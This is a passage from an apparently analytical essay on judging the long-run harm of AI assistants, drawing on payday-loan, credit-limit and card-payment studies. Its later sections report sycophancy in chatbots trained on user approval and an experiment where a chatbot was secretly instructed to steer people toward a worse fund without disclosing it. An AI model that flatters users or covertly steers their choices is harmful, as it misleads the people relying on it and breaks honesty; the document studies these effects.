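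Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, put the harmed shares at 16% and 20% instead. They compare the treatments with each other as well as with doing nothing, so a patient who dies on treatment 1 but would have survived on treatment 2 counts as harmed. They also count everyone whom treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, which is another case of pre-emption. They object to using "no treatment" as the default mainly because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. A developer could use the same default to excuse an assistant that never gives useful advice.

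Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in medicine about whether a decision should depend at all on the share of people harmed. Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients whenever the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl want the probability of harm to count for more than an equal probability of benefit. The average effect is the benefit minus the harm, so the usual rule treats a benefit to one user as cancelling an equal harm to another. That seems too permissive for a product whose losses may fall on the users with the least money.

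A trial doesn't show how many people the assistant harmed. Suppose 20% of users would fall behind on their bills with the assistant and 20% would without it. The trial would produce these results if the same people fell behind either way, in which case the assistant harmed nobody. It would also produce them if the two groups were entirely different people, in which case the assistant caused 20% of users to fall behind and kept another 20% from doing so.

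Researchers can still set limits on the share harmed. If a share p1 falls behind with the assistant and a share p0 without it, the share harmed is at least p1 − p0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. Here that gives a range of 0 to 20%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest limits that the available information allows, called sharp bounds, and ways to estimate them from data.

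Knowing more about the users can narrow the range. Suppose one user in five was short of cash at the start. In that group, 50% fall behind with the assistant and 30% without it. Among everyone else, the figures are 12.5% and 17.5%. The overall rate is still 20% with or without the assistant, but the assistant must have harmed at least 20% of the users who were short of cash, or 4% of all users.

Researchers should choose which subgroups to analyze before they see the results. Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup, but that poorly designed subgroup analysis can produce unreliable findings. Someone who checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the assistant affects nobody.

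Sorting people into groups at the start may not be enough, because the same person can be helped in one month and harmed in another. *For Better and for Worse?* (Dobridge, 2016) found that access to payday loans helped households keep up their spending after hurricanes and blizzards but left them worse off in ordinary periods. A yearly average would mix the benefit with the harm, even if households were grouped by their income at the start of the year.

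## What did credit studies find when they followed borrowers for months?

In 2012 and 2013, about one in ten UK adults applied for a payday loan. The average loan was £260 for 17 days, at an annual rate of around 500%. The UK's financial regulator obtained records from 37 lenders, which had made about 99% of these loans, and had a credit bureau match the records to people's credit files. Gathergood and colleagues used the matched records to follow first-time applicants month by month for about a year after they applied.

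The near-complete coverage matters because someone rejected by one lender can apply to another. A researcher with only one lender's records would count that person as going without a loan. Gathergood and colleagues could see whether the applicant had borrowed elsewhere. They also had the rejected applications, each applicant's score and the score needed to pass for 11 large lenders, which made about 90% of the loans.

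### How a cut-off score can replace a lottery

Economists call the method regression discontinuity. It treats people just above and just below a lender's cut-off score as if they had been split at random. It has four steps.

1. Line up the applicants by score and mark the cut-off.
2. Measure how much the chance of getting a loan jumps at the cut-off. In the UK data it jumped by 45 percentage points, counting loans from any lender within a week. The jump was less than 100 points because some lenders made further checks after scoring, and some rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere.
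3. Measure how much the outcome jumps at the same point. To do this, researchers fit one curve to the people below the cut-off and another to the people above it, and measure the gap between the curves where they meet the cut-off.
4. Divide the second jump by the first:

effect of the loan = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share who get a loan.

Suppose the share of people who miss a payment is 14 percentage points higher just above the cut-off than just below it. Only 45 in every 100 applicants near the cut-off got a loan because they were above it, so those 45 must account for the whole difference. The loan therefore raises their chance of missing a payment by 14 ÷ 0.45, or about 31 percentage points.

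The method fails if something besides the loan changes at the cut-off. For instance, if applicants knew the passing score, the more determined ones might find a way to reach it. But UK lenders each used their own formula, and applicants didn't know the cut-offs. Gathergood and colleagues also checked that applicants weren't bunched just above the cut-off, and that the credit records of applicants on either side had looked the same in the year before they applied.

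### Better for weeks, worse for months

Many outcomes improved slightly in the first two to three months. People who got a loan were less likely to fall behind on their other debts or go over their overdraft limits, though the improvement in overdrafts may have lasted only a month. The effect then reversed and stayed negative for the rest of the year.

The table shows the estimated effects of getting a loan, averaged over each half of the year. "Other credit" leaves out payday loans, because only someone who has taken out a payday loan can miss a payment on one.

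| Outcome | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| New applications for other credit | up 0.59 per person | no clear change |
| Missed a payment on other credit | no clear change | up 31 points |
| Defaulted other credit, as a share of all debt | down 4 points | up 7 points |
| Went over an overdraft limit | up 12 points | up 13 points |

The 31-point rise in missed payments is an increase of about two-thirds over the baseline. The early benefit is less certain than the later harm. Gathergood and colleagues set a strict standard of statistical significance because they were testing 17 main outcomes. The later increases in missed payments, defaults and overdraft breaches all meet that standard, but the four-point fall in defaulted debt doesn't.

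Researchers who stopped following borrowers after 60 days would probably have concluded that payday loans help people keep up with their other debts. Even after six months, they would have found no effect on missed payments on those debts.

The delay is partly because the credit bureaus record a debt as in default only after six months of arrears. Someone who was up to date on a credit card when she took the loan could not be in default on the card 60 days later, no matter what the loan had done to her budget. A short study that used default as its outcome would therefore miss most of the harm.

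The files did contain one early sign. People who got a loan soon started applying for more credit, mostly personal loans. But a researcher at day 60 couldn't have known whether this was harmful, because some borrowers may have been sensibly replacing a payday loan with a cheaper one.

The timing may simply reflect that borrowers get the cash on the first day and have to repay it a few weeks later, as the worker with the $45 advance did. Many borrowers then take another loan. In 2013, the UK customers whom lenders accepted took an average of six loans.

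These results don't prove that every borrower was worse off overall. Cash in an emergency might be worth a year of missed payments, although Gathergood and colleagues note that the cash would have to be extremely valuable. Since 2015, the UK has capped payday loan prices and limited rollovers, so the harm may be smaller today.

### A $300 loan and bankruptcy

The UK study ends after a year. In *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, Skiba and Tobacman (2019) followed borrowers for longer, using a similar cut-off at a payday lender in Texas. The lender rejected 99.6% of first-time applicants below its passing score and approved 96.9% of those above it, so the comparison is cleaner than in the UK. A typical loan was about $300 for two weeks, with a fee of $18 per $100.

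The researchers matched 145,159 applicants by name, postcode and part of their social security number to every personal bankruptcy filing in Texas from 2000 to 2006. Among the 31,892 applicants closest to the cut-off, a passing score raised the share who went bankrupt within a year by 2.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 1.9% among those just below the cut-off. Over two years, the increase was 3.0 points, compared with a rate of 2.8%.

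The estimated effect depends on how wide a range of applicants around the cut-off the analysis includes. With the wider ranges that standard statistical rules recommend, the two-year increase was between 0.7 and 1.9 points. With a very narrow range, the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. Skiba and Tobacman settle on an increase of about one point, which is large for an event this rare and a loan this small. This may be an underestimate, since they couldn't see whether rejected applicants borrowed from other lenders.

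To see how $300 could push someone into bankruptcy, Skiba and Tobacman examined the court papers of about 200 bankrupt applicants near the cut-off. These applicants owed nearly $28,000 on average in unsecured debts, such as credit cards. The typical approved borrower owed this payday lender nothing by the time of filing, so a system that monitored only the payday balance would have recorded the debt as repaid.

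The fees are the more likely cause. Over the following year, applicants with passing scores applied for about five more loans from the same company, borrowed $1,837 more in total and paid $298 more in charges. Those charges added around 7% to the interest that these households probably paid on their other debts. Skiba and Tobacman think this was enough to push some of them into bankruptcy. They infer this from the amounts, and they found less support for other explanations, such as people borrowing as much as they could just before filing.

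Most of the increase in bankruptcies seems to have come from repayment plans that courts later dismissed, typically because the debtor had stopped paying. Those people went through bankruptcy without the debt relief it is meant to provide.

### Loans that seem to have helped

Expensive loans appear to have left people in South Africa better off. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a large lender that suspected its staff were turning away too many people. Loan officers at eight branches sorted the first-time applicants they had rejected into hopeless and borderline cases. For each of the 787 borderline cases, a computer randomly chose whether to tell the officer to approve the loan.

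The officers had a financial incentive to avoid bad loans, and they followed the instruction to approve in only 53% of cases. The researchers therefore used an intention-to-treat comparison, which compares everyone the computer had picked with everyone it hadn't, whether or not they got a loan. Comparing people who got loans with people who didn't would have let the officers' judgement influence who was in each group. The intention-to-treat method keeps the groups random but understates the effect of getting a loan, because many people in the chosen group never got one. That effect is roughly double the figures below.

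The standard loan ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand repaid 1,470 in four equal instalments. Interviewers visited six to twelve months after the application and completed surveys for 626 of the 787 applicants. Most of these loans should have been repaid some time before the visit.

The people picked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. They also had higher incomes, and their households were about 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Everyone had been employed when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs. Transport was one of the most common uses of borrowed money in the survey, and workers who can't pay to get to work or repair their car may lose their jobs.

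But their mental health appears to have got worse. The chosen group did worse by 0.15 standard deviations on an index combining depression and stress, a difference just short of the usual 5% significance level. This evidence is weaker than the rest, partly because a software fault skipped the questions for many respondents. Accounts of the trial also differ on who was affected. The 2008 paper reports the harm among women. *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, reports more stress but less depression among men and no significant effect on women.

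Karlan and Zinman conclude that the loans were beneficial overall because an average of all their outcomes rose by 0.07 standard deviations. The average gives each outcome equal weight, so optimism counts as much as having a job. A reader who cared most about stress could reasonably weigh the same results differently.

They also looked for delayed harm like that found in the UK. About one year and two years after the loans, they obtained credit scores for nearly everyone in the study. People in the chosen group were around 7 percentage points more likely to have a score, which makes it easier to borrow. Their scores were no lower on average, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 2%. This is good evidence against a later wave of defaults, but it doesn't show whether the gains in work and food lasted, because the interviewers visited only once.

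### Two trials of phone loans

Phone-app loans are closer to the cash advances that an AI assistant might suggest. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) studied a lender in Nigeria that approved some applicants at random, regardless of their credit scores. After an average of three months, the approved applicants reported substantially higher well-being. The loans had no significant effect on the other measures of welfare, and the researchers could rule out large short-term gains or losses in income and spending.

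In the UK, the early improvement ended at about three months. The Nigerian borrowers might have continued to feel better, or their well-being might have fallen as repayments accumulated. Only a later measurement could show which happened.

A longer trial in China found harm. In April 2016 a lending app invited users to apply for a higher credit limit, then granted the increases at random. Fu, Li and colleagues analysed 1,279 of the applicants in *Unveiling the villain*. The increases averaged about 2,160 yuan, roughly a tenth of China's annual income per person, and the people who received them borrowed about 1,280 yuan more than the others in the first month. By the end of the year, they were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have had a loan at least 60 days overdue. Across the whole sample, 14.4% of people had had such a loan.

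Some of this increase may have occurred simply because people with higher limits took out more loans on the app, and so had more that could become overdue. The UK study avoided this problem by looking at people's other debts, but Fu and colleagues had repayment records only from the app. The app didn't report defaults to a credit bureau, so a researcher relying on credit files would have seen none of these overdue loans. A 60-day trial would also have missed them, because even a loan issued on the first day could not have been 60 days overdue by the end.

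### Why do the answers differ?

| Study | Loan | People compared | Last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathergood and colleagues | UK payday loan | Applicants near the cut-off | About 1 year | Slight early benefit, then more missed payments |
| Skiba and Tobacman | Texas payday loan | Applicants near the cut-off | 2 years | More bankruptcies |
| Karlan and Zinman | South African four-month loan | Borderline rejected applicants | 6–12 months (survey), about 2 years (credit scores) | More work and less hunger, but more stress |
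| Björkegren and colleagues | Nigerian phone loan | Applicants approved at random or not | About 3 months | Higher well-being |
| Fu and colleagues | Higher limit on a Chinese loan app | Users who asked for more credit | About 8 months | More overdue loans |

Differences in follow-up explain only some of this. The Nigerian trial may have ended too early to find harm, but the South African survey took place six to twelve months after the loans, around when UK borrowers were missing payments. Early benefit followed by later harm is well documented in one market but doesn't hold for every loan.

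Repayment terms could explain more, because a payday borrower typically repays the whole sum at once, which is harder on the next month's budget than the four instalments of the South African loan. A single Texas loan cost less than the South African one, at $18 per $100 borrowed compared with 47 rand per 100. Borrowing in Texas became more expensive only when someone took the loan a third time. None of these studies varied the repayment schedule at random, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

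The borrowers also differed in that everyone in the South African study had a job and could lose their wages. Skiba and Tobacman report that the Texas applicants had long-standing financial trouble, with credit scores that had averaged in the bottom quarter nationally for at least five years. For people in that position, a short loan may only postpone the problem and add a fee.

A trial in the Philippines also suggests that a good result in one population may not carry over to another. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, used a similar design with small-business owners in Manila. The results did not support the usual argument that such loans raise profits, expand businesses and let households consume more.

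The effect of a loan also depends on what people do without it. Informal moneylenders in South Africa charged 30% to 100% a month, so even a loan at a 200% annual rate could be an improvement. In the UK, applicants who were narrowly refused a payday loan didn't turn to other expensive credit, in contrast with some evidence from US loan bans. Many seem to have borrowed less, and their finances held up better.

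Researchers can also reach different answers because they measure different things. A credit file records a missed payment but not a job kept or a meal skipped. If payday loans helped some UK borrowers get to work, Gathergood and colleagues could not have seen it. The measured effect can differ even between two financial outcomes. Skiba and Tobacman had earlier studied the same lender's applicants with Neil Bhutta and found only small effects on credit scores and late payments. Those estimates were imprecise enough to be compatible with the rise in bankruptcies, but a reader of that paper alone would probably have concluded that the loans did little.

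Incomplete records can also hide an effect. Another UK study found that getting a payday loan did no further damage to applicants' credit scores. Gathergood and colleagues point out that its data came from one lender with about 2.3% of the market, so some rejected applicants may have borrowed elsewhere. That lender's loans also ran for six months, unusually long for a UK payday loan.

### Only the borderline cases

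The UK, Texas and South African results all concern marginal borrowers. A cut-off shows the loan's effect only on people who score close to it, and the South African lottery included only borderline rejections. These are the right people for a regulator to study when considering what would happen if lenders became slightly stricter or more lenient, but they may be a poor guide to the average customer.

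Gathergood and colleagues also tried to estimate effects for applicants who weren't near the approval cutoff. They compared all accepted applicants with all rejected applicants, adjusting for age, income and other recorded differences. The harm appeared smaller for people with higher credit scores. This is plausible, because people with savings or a credit card can absorb a fee more easily. But people with good scores who apply for payday loans are an unusual group, and the researchers warn that these estimates are probably biased.

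This limits how far the credit studies' findings apply to assistants, whose users range from people with no debts to people whom every lender would refuse. The average effect across all these users could be much smaller than 31 points, even if the effect on those short of money were just as large.

### Credit limits that rise on their own

Borrowers applied for all the loans discussed so far, but credit card companies also raise people's credit limits without being asked. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026), in *More Credit, More Debt*, examined this practice using Federal Reserve data covering more than 70% of the US card market. About 12% of cards get a higher limit each year, and banks initiate roughly 80% of these increases, using algorithms that cardholders can't inspect.

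In a given quarter, the banks automatically raise the credit limits of nearly 4% of cardholders with revolving debt, compared with 2% of those who pay in full. An automatic increase is most likely for people whose revolving debt is between 30% and 70% of their limit. When customers ask for an increase, the two groups get one equally often.

Suppose a cardholder owes $700 on a card with a $2,500 limit, so she is using 28% of it. The bank raises the limit to $3,500, and the share in use drops to 20%, although she still owes $700. Over the following months the share climbs back to 28%, the same as before the increase, but she now owes $980, which is $280 more.

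These figures are close to the averages in the data. After an automatic increase in the credit limit, the share that borrowers used fell, then returned to its old level within about six months. Debt rose by around 30% of the extra credit, and even people who had been using little of their limit borrowed more. A bank that tracked only the share in use would see an improvement in the first month and no change after six, even though the customer's debt had grown by 40%.

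This comparison isn't randomised, and in their longer paper, *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2025), Bord, Kovacs and Moran say it should not be treated as causal. Banks choose whom to offer more credit, and if they choose people who are about to borrow more anyway, some of the extra debt would have appeared without the increase. The paper cites an experiment by Deniz Aydin that assigned credit limits at random, in which total debt rose by about 18% of the extra credit. So more credit does seem to cause more debt, but the 30% figure probably overstates how much. The longer paper also puts the recovery at eight months.

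Bord and colleagues rely on a model of household behaviour to assess whether the extra debt harms people. They simulate a ban on automatic increases for people with revolving debt, similar to a UK rule for people in persistent debt. In the model, the ban makes households better off on average, by the equivalent of 1.1% more consumption. That result depends on assuming that some cardholders struggle with self-control and would be better off without the temptation. Cardholders without that problem end up slightly worse off, because they have less credit to fall back on in a bad month.

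## Do users' own choices and ratings reveal the harm?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference. It gives a defender of AI assistants a short answer to the worries about cumulative harm:

1. Users know their own interests better than any evaluator does.
2. Nobody forces them to use the assistant, and they keep coming back.
3. So the assistant must be doing them good.

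There are good reasons to accept the first premise. The payday borrower knows that her boss fires people for being late and that her sister always lends her money, but someone scoring a reply doesn't. High ratings support the same argument, because a stranger needs a good reason to tell satisfied users that they are wrong.

But the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. On the second payday, the borrower is short because the app has just taken back the first $45. Another advance may well be her best option that day. Taking it shows only that she prefers it to a week without enough food, not that she prefers 26 advances to none, because by then she can no longer choose none. Only the first advance came close to being a choice about the whole series, and only if she expected the rest.

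### Printing the total on an envelope

*Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2010) tested whether borrowers change their minds when they see what a series of loans costs. In 2008, staff at 77 stores of a large US payday lender handed customers their cash in specially printed envelopes. The researchers randomly chose which envelope each store used each day.

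One envelope compared the annual interest rate on a typical payday loan, 443%, with the 16% charged on a credit card. Another showed the total fees in dollars. A $300 payday loan costs $45 for two weeks and $270 if it is renewed for three months, while the same debt on a credit card costs $2.50 and $15. A third showed how many times people typically renew a loan before paying it off. The control group got the lender's ordinary envelope. Some customers also received a savings planner.

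Over almost four months, customers with the ordinary envelope borrowed in 54% of pay periods. The envelope with the dollar totals lowered that rate by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. The full effect took about one pay period to appear, perhaps because people first had to find the money to repay their existing loan. The planner had no effect. The other two envelopes seemed to reduce borrowing, but only the dollar totals had a statistically significant effect in every version of the main analysis.

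The envelope gave customers little information that they couldn't have worked out themselves. The stores posted their fees on the wall, and $270 is six times $45. Yet when the researchers later phoned 185 of the customers, about 40% said they didn't know what a $300 loan would cost over three months. Most of those who gave a figure named the fee for a single pay period.

Printing the $270 total on an envelope affected borrowing, so some borrowers had apparently been deciding whether the cash was worth $45 without weighing the total. The credit card comparison on the same envelope may also have contributed. The records came from one lender, so some customers could have gone to a rival, but the effect was just as large in the few stores with little or no competition nearby.

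Most of the borrowing continued. Bertrand and Morse leave open whether the remaining borrowers were already choosing well or the envelope was too weak to change their minds.

A developer could run the same experiment with an assistant. Halfway through the year, the payday borrower has paid about $88 in fees. The assistant could tell half of the users in her position how much they have paid in fees before they take the next advance. If those users then take fewer advances than the other half, their earlier choices were poor evidence of what they wanted.

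### Borrowers who know they will be back

For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2020), Allcott, Kim and colleagues asked 1,205 customers of a payday lender in Indiana in early 2019 to estimate their chance of taking out another payday loan within eight weeks. The researchers then checked these estimates against a state database that covers every payday lender.

On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again at 70%, and 74% of the control group did so. The researchers also asked 103 academics, regulators and other specialists to guess the borrowers' forecasts, telling them that about 70% would borrow again. The specialists' average guess was 40%. The borrowers predicted their own borrowing much better than the specialists thought they would, as a defender of revealed preference would expect.

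Inexperienced borrowers were worse at predicting their own borrowing. Those who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. They were closest to their first loan, when foresight matters most. This may help explain why Gathergood and colleagues, who followed first-time applicants, found so much harm in the UK. However, nobody recorded what those applicants expected.

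More experienced borrowers were right, on average, about whether they would borrow again. They may have learned from earlier loans, or people who had misjudged badly may have stopped borrowing and so never entered the sample. But borrowers can expect to return without knowing how much the loans will cost them. Allcott and colleagues describe the customers in the envelope experiment as first-time borrowers, but those customers had taken an average of nine loans in the previous year, and the dollar totals still changed what they did.

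J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* concludes that experience under normal conditions doesn't help people predict their behaviour under unfamiliar ones. The researchers offered some borrowers $100 if they took no payday loans for eight weeks. Borrowers expected this to cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%, but 70% of those offered the money still borrowed, only about four percentage points fewer than in the control group. Experienced borrowers predicted the effect of the offer no better than beginners.

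Users are probably worse at foreseeing the effects of an AI assistant than experienced payday borrowers are at foreseeing their next loan. Assistants are still unfamiliar to many users, and companies keep changing them. Borrowers also get a due date and a bill, while users get no similar notice that a skill or friendship is fading. A developer could easily test part of this by asking new users how often they expect to use the assistant, then comparing their answers with records of their actual use.

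### Wanting to stop, but not today

A borrower can foresee the next loan and still wish she wouldn't take it. One reason is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often write the value of a plan as

u(0) + β[δu(1) + δ²u(2) + …].

Here u(0) is how well things go today, and u(1), u(2) and so on are how well they go in later periods. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which discounts outcomes steadily more the longer the wait. The factor β reduces the weight of all later periods by the same proportion. Someone with no present bias has a β of 1.

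Suppose a borrower can repay $100 this payday or $115 two weeks later. She counts future costs at 75% of their size (β = 0.75), and we ignore ordinary impatience over such a short time. On payday, the $100 counts in full and the later $115 feels like $86, so she waits. A month earlier, both costs were in the future and felt like $75 and $86, so she would have planned to repay at the first opportunity. If she faces the same choice every payday, she keeps paying $15 to put off something she had planned to do.

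Allcott and colleagues measured present bias by asking how much guaranteed money borrowers would accept in place of the $100 reward for avoiding payday loans. A borrower might expect the reward to lower her chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%. The 30% chance that she wouldn't have borrowed anyway makes the reward worth $30 to her. In another 20% of cases, she gives up a loan worth somewhere between nothing and $100 to her, so she gains about $50 on average, which adds $10. If she is content with her future choices and doesn't mind risk, she should therefore value the reward at about $40.

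The borrowers valued it at $52 on average, even though their dislike of risk should have pushed the figure below $40. This is probably because they were willing to pay for help in not borrowing. More than half said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10% didn't want any. The researchers estimate an average β between 0.74 and 0.83.

So these borrowers kept returning to a product that many of them wanted to use less, but they wouldn't necessarily be better off without it. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans or tightening caps on loan size makes borrowers worse off. Limits on repeat borrowing help in some versions of the model by pushing people to repay sooner, as they had wanted to. A 2021 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers*, presents the paper as showing that most common regulations leave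 borrowers worse off.

The model allows for present bias and wrong forecasts, but otherwise assumes that people's demand for loans reflects what the loans are worth to them. If borrowers also fail to add up the fees, as the envelope experiment suggests, the model probably overstates the benefit.

Users' choices about future use may reveal more than the use itself. The payday borrower could decide, when she isn't short of money, whether the assistant should stop suggesting advances after two in a row. If many users chose that setting, it would be good evidence that they see repeated advances as a problem. Low take-up would be weaker evidence that they don't, because people who want to borrow less may still want the option in an emergency. Many of the Indiana borrowers wanted more motivation to borrow less but thought a limit on repeat borrowing would be bad for them.

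### When users like being agreed with

Ratings have a similar weakness, because users give them before they know how the advice turned out. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an assistant about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true. Each reply might earn a good rating, but hearing the same answer for weeks can keep the person from facing the obvious.

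Researchers call unjustified agreement of this kind sycophancy. Anderson and colleagues argue that it is a predictable result of training on users' approval. They cite work by Cheng and colleagues from 2025 and 2026, which found that models endorse questionable views of a situation far more often than people do, and that sycophantic models make users more dependent and less inclined to act considerately towards others. If dependence brings people back, a rise in return visits could be a sign of harm.

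Users don't always welcome flattery. OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, and Anderson and colleagues note that users complained first that the assistant was too affirming, then that it had become cold. Feedback can evidently expose faults that users notice, but it is less likely to expose bad advice that sounds reasonable.

### Satisfied with the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment from the University of Bayreuth that tested that case by having people choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Each participant first decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

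Someone who invests all 100 units in fund A gets 98 into the fund and keeps 91% of the proceeds, so the investment is worth 89.2 units before any growth. In fund B, the same person gets 94 units in and keeps 97%, which leaves 91.2. Fund B therefore pays this person about 2% more whatever the index does. Fund A is always better for anyone investing 66 units or less. Economists say the better fund dominates the other because it pays more in every possible outcome, so the investor's attitude to risk doesn't matter.

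Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers told it to steer each person subtly towards one fund, picked at random, and never to reveal this. The model could give good advice, since it was right 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked it for the better fund in a separate check.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
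|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid to promote one fund | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. Telling people that the bank might profit from their decision made no detectable difference, though they weren't told which choice would benefit the bank. Understanding the task didn't protect people much either. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

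The questionnaire asked people how satisfied they were with the advice and how much it had influenced them, but did not directly ask whether they noticed it was misleading. They rated the neutrally presented chatbot 4.08 out of 5 for satisfaction when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, so some of them may have noticed a problem. But the human advisers averaged only 3.55, even though nearly two-thirds of the people they advised chose the better fund. A company that went by satisfaction would therefore have preferred the misleading chatbot to the human advisers.

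Participants noticed the chatbot's influence to some extent, rating it 3.39 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.83 for the human advisers. They seem to have known that the chatbot was affecting their decision but not that it was making the decision worse, which would make the harm hard for even honest users to report.

Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt a review of an adviser, but only alongside a direct comparison of the products. That seems right, since the ratings fell when the advice was bad. The experiment covered a single choice, in which picking the worse fund cost less than 9 pence on average. People might check a chatbot's advice more carefully before investing their pension, or less carefully after months of good advice.

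### Who decides what counts as harm?

Overruling a satisfied user risks paternalism, especially when a company changes what the assistant will do as a result. An evaluator might see isolation in someone who talks to an assistant every evening, while the user, who is housebound, considers it the best part of the day. The evaluator may be right, but needs better grounds than a dislike of how the user lives.

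Anderson and colleagues respond by proposing an optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. In this mode, the assistant would give brief reasons when it disagreed, and the user could always overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Evaluators would also still have to decide what counts as harm, and their decision would affect the result.

Regret is the standard closest to the user's own judgement. An evaluator asks people afterwards whether they would make the same choices again. But people can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly, and they can't regret a loss they never discover, such as the higher return a saver would have earned from another fund. A flattering assistant might also talk users out of regrets they ought to have.

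Another standard is the user's own earlier goals. If the payday borrower says in January that she wants to be free of advances by summer, and by December she has taken 26, the evaluator can call that a failure without imposing outside values. Allcott and colleagues use a version of this standard when they judge regulations by what borrowers would want before temptation arises. They acknowledge that it is controversial, because it isn't obvious why her goals in January should override what she wants in June. Her child may have fallen ill in March, and borrowing more may have been the right response. The evaluator would have to let people revise their goals and distinguish a considered revision from giving in to temptation.

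Measuring objective loss avoids these problems where it applies. In the Bayreuth experiment, one fund could be called worse because it paid less in every case and offered nothing in return. The borrower's advance was a loss in the same sense if her employer would have paid part of her wages early, for free, on the same day. Few real decisions are this clear. Even in the experiment, which fund was better depended on how much the person invested, and there is no similar way to calculate the value of a friendship.

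For debt, an evaluator could start with objective loss, counting the fees users paid when the same money was available to them for less. Where no such comparison exists, the goals users wrote down at the start are probably the fairest standard. Regret is still useful for finding harms nobody thought to ask about. But the evaluator should show users the total before asking whether they regret it, and the assistant shouldn't be the one to ask.

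## Can early measures stand in for long-run outcomes?

The rise in missed payments after UK payday loans appeared only in the second half of the year. Developers often replace an assistant within months, so a developer who waited that long for a trial's results might learn about a version that nobody uses any more. Evaluators therefore look for a proxy, something they can measure early or cheaply in place of the outcome that matters.

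Online platforms usually estimate long-run outcomes by running a short experiment and extrapolating. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months, although the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year. Sigerson and colleagues think developers may face a similar problem when they change a chatbot's model or its standing instructions.

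### An experiment that looked like a success

The UK's financial regulator was concerned about people who pay only the minimum on their credit cards. The minimum usually covers the month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance, so the debt shrinks slowly. Someone who owes £1,000 at 18.9% interest, stops using the card and pays only the minimum will take 18 and a half years to clear the debt. Paying a fixed £25 a month, roughly the first minimum payment, would clear it in about five years.

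People who open a credit card online can usually set up automatic payments of the minimum, a fixed amount or the full balance. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hiding the minimum option would reduce debt. The experiment covered 40,708 cards that a large UK lender issued in early 2017. Half of the new cardholders, chosen at random, saw all three options. The other half saw only the fixed and full payments, though they could still set up automatic minimum payments by phoning the lender.

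| Measure | Effect of hiding the minimum option |
|---|---|
| Set up automatic minimum payments (second statement) | down from 37% of cardholders to 10% |
| Paid exactly the minimum (after six months) | down 7 points, or 23% |
| Total paid over six months | no clear change |
| Debt after six months | no clear change |

A second lender withdrew after a week, worried by how many people were choosing different payments, so it evidently expected those choices to matter.

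Hiding the minimum payment option had no clear effect on credit card debt. After six months, people who hadn't seen the option owed £4 more on average than those who had (95% confidence interval: £30 less to £38 more), and the average debt was £1,963. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues calculate that debt would have fallen by about 4.5%, or roughly £88, if the only effect had been to change which type of payment people set up. The confidence interval rules out a fall that large.

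### Where the £88 went

Many cardholders who switched to a fixed payment offset the change by choosing a low one. The share of people with fixed payments rose by 17 percentage points, but the share with fixed payments above the minimum rose by only 9. The gap widened over time because balances on new cards tend to grow, which raises the minimum until it exceeds the fixed amount.

The share of people with any kind of automatic payment was 4 percentage points lower, and missed payments rose by about 0.4 points a month, from a base of just under 4%. Most of these people probably just forgot to pay, since the share who fell two or more payments behind didn't rise.

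People also paid less by hand. Over the six months, cardholders who hadn't seen the minimum option paid about £27 more automatically and £19 less manually, so the total hardly changed. (The fall in manual payments isn't statistically significant by itself.)

Guttman-Kenney and colleagues think the main reason is that people had no spare cash. Of the 3,753 cardholders whose bank balances they could see, only 13% had nothing in the bank or were overdrawn on a single day a month before opening the card. But half had fallen to about zero at some point in the previous 90 days. An assistant that checked a user's balance once, just after payday, could miss such a low point and recommend a payment the user can't afford.

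Guttman-Kenney (2025), in *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments*, tested an even earlier proxy, people's answers about what they would do. In an online experiment, UK cardholders who couldn't see the minimum payment said they would pay an extra 12.4% of their balance. But when a US lender hid the minimum from some customers on its payment screen, those customers paid no more over six statements than the others. Some entered an amount that was too low, got a warning that stated the minimum, and then paid that amount or slightly more.

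### Lower fees on the card, higher fees at the bank

The UK researchers also checked people's other credit cards and found no change in their total card debt. This check was sensible because a gain on one account can be offset by a loss on another.

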